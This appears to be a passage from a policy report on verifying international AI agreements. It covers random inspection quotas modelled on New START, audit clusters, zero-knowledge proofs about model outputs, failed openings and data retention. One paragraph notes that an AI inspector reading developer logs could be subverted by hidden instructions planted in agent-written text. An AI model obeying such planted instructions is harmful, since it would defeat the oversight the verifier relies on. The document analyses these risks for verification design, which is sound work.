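Limits by category protect a valuable project from repeated challenges. START I allowed at most two warhead inspections a year at any one base, and New START allowed Type One inspectors to visit no more than two facilities twice. An AI agreement could similarly limit the challenges for cause against one project. But once the verifier has used them, the developer knows that the project will face no more of them that year, which recreates the waiting problem on a smaller scale. Random draws should therefore still cover the project.

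If unused challenges carry over from year to year, the verifier has less reason to use them up on weak suspicions each December. Without a limit, though, a verifier that gets six challenges a year could save them for five years and use all 30 on one project just before a product launch. Capping the total at two years' worth would be a reasonable compromise.

Under a related rule in New START, inspectors could leave a missile base without using one of their ten inspections if fewer than half of its deployed missiles were present. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine-launched missiles and 70 percent for bombers. Under a log agreement, a random draw that hits an empty padding leaf could similarly not count against the quota. The verifier would see more real entries, and the developer would have less to gain from excessive padding.

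New START also gave inspectors extra access when a declaration was wrong. If they opened a silo that was supposed to be empty and found a missile, they could count its warheads in addition to those on the missile they had already chosen. A failed opening in an AI log could similarly entitle the verifier to see more entries from the same project or hour.

Such increases can get out of hand because honest developers also trigger alarms. Suppose one harmless entry in 1,000 looks like a violation, and every alarm adds 300 random openings. The extra openings can cause further alarms, so an initial quota of 300 grows to an average of

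300 / (1 − 0.001 × 300) ≈ 429

That exposes slightly more than the two sensitive entries a month that the developer was willing to accept. If every alarm added 1,000 openings, each alarm would cause one more alarm on average, and the rule would not limit the expected total. The agreement would then need a ceiling, or a second check before an alarm added openings.

Parties of unequal size will disagree about what counts as equal treatment, for example when one developer logs a million entries a month and another logs 100,000.

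| Monthly quota | Chance of catching violations in 1% of entries | Chance of catching a 100-entry project |
|---|---|---|
| Large log, 300 openings | 95% | 3% |
| Small log, 300 openings | 95% | 26% |
| Small log, 30 openings | 26% | 3% |

An equal quota for every developer gives the same chance of catching a violation that fills a given share of the log, while a quota proportional to the developer's size gives the same chance of catching a project of a given size. The proportional rule fits better if the agreement is meant to stop particular experiments, which can be equally dangerous in a large or small laboratory. Size should be measured in chips or chip-hours rather than log entries, because a developer could otherwise reduce its quota by combining many actions into one entry. New START gave both sides the same inspection quota, which was easier to defend between two countries with similar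 arsenals than it would be between AI developers of very different sizes.

The quota also has to limit the total number of entries that a developer must open. If a dozen verifiers could each draw 300 entries from the same million-entry log, the developer would open about 3,600 a month and expose 18 sensitive ones. The CFE Treaty limited the number of inspections that each state had to receive, whoever sent the inspectors. With a committed log, all the verifiers could rely on one draw of 300, since each can check the beacon's number and verify the openings against the same root. Challenges for cause are harder to share, because each one that a verifier uses leaves fewer of the six for the others.

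## What happens when an entry is opened, or cannot be?

When an entry is opened, the verifier may learn everything in it, only a verdict on it, or one proven fact about it, depending on the method the two sides have agreed on. An opening may fail because of an accident or cheating, so the agreement needs a fixed procedure for telling them apart.

Suppose the random draw has picked entry 20,391, in which agent R-12 replaced eleven lines of optimizer.py.

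| Setting | What the verifier learns | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the entry | Everything in the opened fields | The prover trusts the inspectors to keep its secrets |
| An auditing environment examines it | An agreed verdict, plus anything that leaks | Each side trusts its own computers, and both trust the cables, the enclosure and the guards |
| The prover gives a zero-knowledge proof | That the entry satisfies one stated rule | The mathematics, the program that expresses the rule and, in some systems, a setup step |

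### Inspectors read the entry

The developer hands over the entry, its salt and its inclusion proof, and the inspector's laptop recomputes the root for 14 March. If it matches the committed root, the inspector reads the eleven lines and judges whether they are a standard recipe or a new training method. She can also ask to see the rest of the file or question the engineer who supervises R-12.

This setting is best for handling surprises, but it also reveals the most. The inspector can't forget the eleven lines, and her laptop would have to stay in the building because it holds a copy of them. The verifier needs to trust only its own staff and equipment, but the developer has to trust a foreign government to keep what it learns confidential.

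States could use human inspectors sooner than the alternatives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the verification methods it surveyed needed years of research, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, could often replace them.

### Computers examine the entry inside the building

In Cankaya's design, the entry goes to at least three small computer clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They have different suppliers, hardware and software, so a single hidden flaw is unlikely to affect all three. Together they might fill only three server racks, inside the prover's data center but cut off from its network. Applied to entry 20,391, the procedure is:

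1. The verifier sends the challenged hash over a one-way optical link. The sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser, so nothing should travel back.
2. The prover supplies the entry and its salt, and fiber splitters deliver identical copies to all the clusters.
3. Each cluster recomputes the hash. For a compute job such as entry 20,417, it also re-runs the work.
4. Each cluster screens the entry for violations.
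5. The clusters compare their verdicts. A result leaves only if they all match, and both sides receive the same copy.

If the entry passes, the result can consist of the challenged hash alone. If it fails, the result can point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The verifier, without seeing the eleven lines, learns whether they broke the rules.

Arms-control researchers have built similar systems for nuclear warheads. Cankaya cites CIVET, which analyzes radiation measurements from a warhead and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no conclusion. Judging the purpose of code is harder. One option is an AI inspector, as in a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, where a language model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". But the files might contain hidden instructions to the model, and a log full of text written by AI agents has many places to hide them.

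If each side brought its own AI inspector, ordinary differences in judgment would block many results, so the two sides would probably have to agree on one screening program. The prover must approve the program because a verifier that could run any program could extract a secret such as the learning rate one answer at a time, by asking whether it is above 0.001, then whether it is above 0.002. Cankaya notes that even a very simple device can check that both sides have signed a program before it runs.

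### The prover proves a rule without showing the entry

In the third setting, the prover gives the verifier a mathematical proof of a statement such as:

"I know an entry m and a salt r such that H(0x00, r, m) is a leaf under the root for 14 March, and m satisfies rule R."

The verifier checks the proof and learns nothing else about m or r. None of the verifier's equipment handles the plaintext. Cankaya's second plan is to replace the auditing environment with such proofs if they become practical.

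Perry's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies these methods to a committed log of American and Russian warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records with fields such as time, location, status, parts and last operation. Whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner does four things.

1. It commits to the new record with a small Merkle tree that has one salted leaf per field.
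2. It includes the previous record's root as one of the fields, which links the two records.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the new record may follow the previous one under the treaty's rules. For example, dismantlement must happen at a designated site, and a journey must take a plausible time.
4. It sends the commitment and the proof to the other country, which checks the proof in about 23 milliseconds.

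At agreed intervals, the other country can challenge a record and ask for particular fields, such as the location and the operation. Until then, it can't tell which records belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

Every record comes with a proof that it obeys the rules, so the other country can check this even for records it never opens. But a false record can also obey the rules, so Perry relies on each country's need for accurate records of its own warheads, since errors could lead to loss or theft, and on the risk that satellites or spies will expose a lie.

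Opening one field can also reveal something about a sealed record. If a warhead's latest operation was maintenance rather than transport, the previous record must show the same location. An AI log with strict rules would have the same weakness. If every change of model required an entry, an opened entry showing that R-12 was running M-4 would also reveal that it had been running M-4 since the last change.

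The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies demonstrated the prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Each proof took more than four minutes to prepare and about 33 minutes to generate on a cloud computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, but is only 384 bytes long. If proofs about AI entries took as long, a developer with a million entries a month would need about 850 such computers to generate a proof for every entry. One computer could generate proofs for the 300 entries in a random draw in about eight days.

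Much of that time is spent computing the hash functions. As in the North Korean scheme, each country contributes one function, and Perry joins their outputs. Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, would need about 200 times fewer steps than the American function alone. Joining the outputs protects secrecy less well than it prevents tampering, because the other country sees both outputs and could exploit a weakness in either function.

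The proof system also has a setup step that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the two countries would have to generate them jointly, in a way that is safe if at least one country destroys its share.

For an AI agreement, the harder problem is that rule R has to be an exact program. "The job used at most 64 chips" is easy to write as a program, but "the eleven lines contain no new training method" is not. The developer could instead prove that an agreed screening model had read the entry and classed it as harmless, but proving what a language model did takes a lot of computation.

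### What a proof about a language model costs

Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. The earlier estimate of 11,000 proofs a day from 100 chips is based on this rate.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents at public prices. It also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for a far larger model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures for training as well, including those for VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves how well a finished model performs.

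| System | What it proves | Reported time on one chip | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | A window of 1,024 tokens, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | Yes |
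| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Yes |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems use different hardware and security levels. The systems also differ in what they check. By default, FlashProve checks only the most likely next token in each window. Sable covers the whole reply but reveals some values from the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

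A developer also can't use Sable after a challenge to prove what an ordinary model produced. AI chips normally calculate with rounded decimals, while Sable's proofs work with whole numbers. Sable proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, whose preferred next token matched the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions in one test. The developer would have to run that version from the start. Otherwise, the proof would have to reproduce the chip's rounding, which Cankaya calls an open problem.

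Proofs of training are further from practical use. Proving one fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving all of entry 20,417 would take 416,000 chip-hours, or 1.7 days on the entire 10,000-chip cluster. *zkLLMPoT* avoids this computation by proving only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on text the auditor chooses. This does not show what method produced the model, and a restriction on research would apply to the method.

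### Four ways an opening can fail

| Failure | Possible accident | Possible cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The prover can't produce the entry or its salt | A disk failed or a key was lost | The prover deleted it |
| The entry doesn't match its hash | A bit flipped or the file format changed | The prover edited the entry |
| A re-run gives a different output | The record lists the wrong software version or batch size | The job was not what the prover claimed |
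| The checking computers disagree | One of them has a fault | One side's computer gives a false verdict on purpose |

A missing or mismatched entry fails the challenge outright. If the output differs or the computers disagree, Cankaya calls for an investigation but leaves its form open because it is partly a political matter. But the log allows several technical tests.

A flipped bit is easy to identify. An entry of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so the developer can flip each one in turn and hash the results in a fraction of a second. If one version matches the commitment, it must be the original text, because nobody can find a different text with the same hash. Two flipped bits leave only about 32 million versions to try. If the developer had replaced all eleven lines, this search would find no match.

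Losing a salt is worse, because the developer may still have the true text but nobody can connect it to the hash without the salt, and the developer could just as well present a false text. The agreement should therefore treat a missing salt like a missing entry. After a day of forbidden work, a developer might pretend to have lost the key behind all of that day's salts. Drawing a few entries from every day's log soon after midnight would reveal a missing key before an informant has told the verifier anything about that day.

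If re-running a model's reply gives a different output, the developer may have recorded the batch size incorrectly. The clusters can try other batch sizes to see whether one reproduces the reply exactly.

Disagreement between the clusters is the hardest failure to interpret. A result is released only if all the verdicts match, so the prover's cluster could block a finding of guilt by reporting that the entry is fine. A blocked result therefore can't count as a pass.

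### How a deliberate fault leaks information

The verifier's cluster can use the same rule to send a signal. Hidden code in the cluster could search the entries for a particular military project and give a wrong verdict if it finds it. No result would then leave the environment, and the verifier outside would learn that the project exists. Cankaya notes that each such fault can leak one bit.

As with a network tap, the cluster can leak more by choosing which openings fail. If the agreement allows up to two faults in 300 openings a month, the cluster can choose among 45,151 patterns of failure, or about 15 bits. Sending the eleven lines from entry 20,391, at roughly 5,280 bits, would take about 28 years, but a single yes or no could get out in the first month. Retries make the leak larger, because the number of failed attempts can also carry a message. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree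 in advance on the fault rate above which suspicion is justified, but doesn't say what it should be.

### Refusals, accidents and exceptions

If the penalty for refusing to open an entry is smaller than the penalty for a proven violation, a cheater will refuse whenever the draw picks a bad entry. Suppose the penalty for a violation is ten times the gain from cheating, but the penalty for a refusal is only half the gain. With a 95 percent chance that the draw picks a bad entry, the cheater expects to lose 0.475 of its gain, so it still comes out ahead. The penalty for a refusal would have to be slightly more than the gain to deter cheating.

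But an honest developer will sometimes be unable to open an entry. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a 10,000-chip cluster would have about five failures a day. Most of them wouldn't damage the log. But if one opening in 1,000 failed for innocent reasons, a developer with 300 openings a month would have a 97 percent chance of at least one failed opening a year. If every failed opening counted as a violation, nearly every honest developer would be accused within a year. Cankaya cites the mistaken prewar claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous evidence.

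Perry handles accidents by having a country declare them when they happen. In one example, a blizzard delays a Russian train carrying a warhead by 24 hours, which breaks the treaty's time limit. Russia can't produce the usual proof, so it marks the record as an exception, proves only that it has done so, and opens the field that explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

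An agreement could require an AI developer to report a failed disk on the day it fails. If the report comes before the beacon publishes the number used to draw entries, the developer can't have invented the loss in response to the draw. The developer could still report its worst entries as lost every night, so the agreement would also have to limit how many reported losses are accepted without an inspection.

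### From a retry to an inspection

Cankaya asks for an agreed procedure that increases disclosure and investigation step by step until the parties can tell whether error or malice caused the failure. The steps below are one possible version, inferred from the tests above.

1. Retry. The developer has a day to open the entry again from a backup, on different hardware. It gets at most two attempts, because retries can leak information.
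2. Explanation. The developer states the cause in writing, for example that a failed disk destroyed everything R-12 logged between midnight and 3 a.m. on 14 March.
3. Wider sampling. A new random draw picks 20 entries that should have survived if the explanation is true. If a tenth of those entries are also missing, the draw will show it with 88 percent probability.
4. Inspection. Inspectors examine the failed disk and its repair records, interview the staff, and read related entries directly if necessary.
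5. Ruling. By a fixed date, a joint commission decides whether the cause was an error or cheating. If the developer has blocked the inspection, the failure counts as a violation.

A verifier that wants to steal secrets could cause faults on purpose to reach the later steps, which reveal more of the developer's work. So if the verifier's own cluster caused the fault, the investigation should start there.

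### Who keeps the records, and for how long?

The prover stores the entries and salts, while the verifier needs to store little more than the roots and whatever it has opened. In Perry's protocol, 10,000 warhead updates a day for 30 years would take up only about 22 gigabytes on the verifier's side.

A developer's own log is also small. A million entries a month, at 10 kilobytes each, add up to 120 gigabytes a year. The data needed to re-run jobs take up far more space. If the developer saved a copy of a one-terabyte model every ten minutes during the job recorded in entry 20,417, the copies from that job alone would take up about 40 terabytes.

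Keeping all the traffic that a network tap has hashed is a much larger task. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens a second, each in its own 200-byte wrapper. A year of this traffic comes to about 1,260 petabytes and would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At €500 each, the early 2026 price, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, not including servers, electricity or backups. If two copies of everything were kept for two years, the drives would cost about €90 million.

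Cankaya and colleagues call their figure a pessimistic upper bound and still put it below 1 percent of the data center's cost. If the prover could rebuild the wrappers exactly and stored only the tokens, at three bytes each, a year's tokens would take up about 19 petabytes, or roughly €340,000 worth of drives.

The prover would keep the data for as long as the agreement requires, or for as long as it wants to be able to show that it complied. Longer storage gives thieves more time to steal the data. Perry's design derives all of a country's secret numbers from one long-term key. When a country opens a field, the inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighboring field. If that neighboring field has only a few possible values, a thief with both the proof and the key could find the actual value by trying each one.

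Once the developer destroys an entry and its salt, the hash the verifier still holds is practically useless for guessing the contents. Unsalted hashes from a tap stay vulnerable to guessing after the developer deletes the traffic, because the verifier can keep them and try again with faster chips and better language models. Deletion also can't undo earlier openings or the conclusions the verifier has drawn from them.

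If the agreement collapses, the verifier keeps the roots, the verdicts and anything its inspectors remember. The verifier's cluster in the auditing environment has handled the developer's code and perhaps its model weights, so the developer will want to destroy that hardware before anyone removes it. The developer can also delete every entry and salt it still holds. If the developer was cheating, the verifier could then no longer use the roots to prove it.
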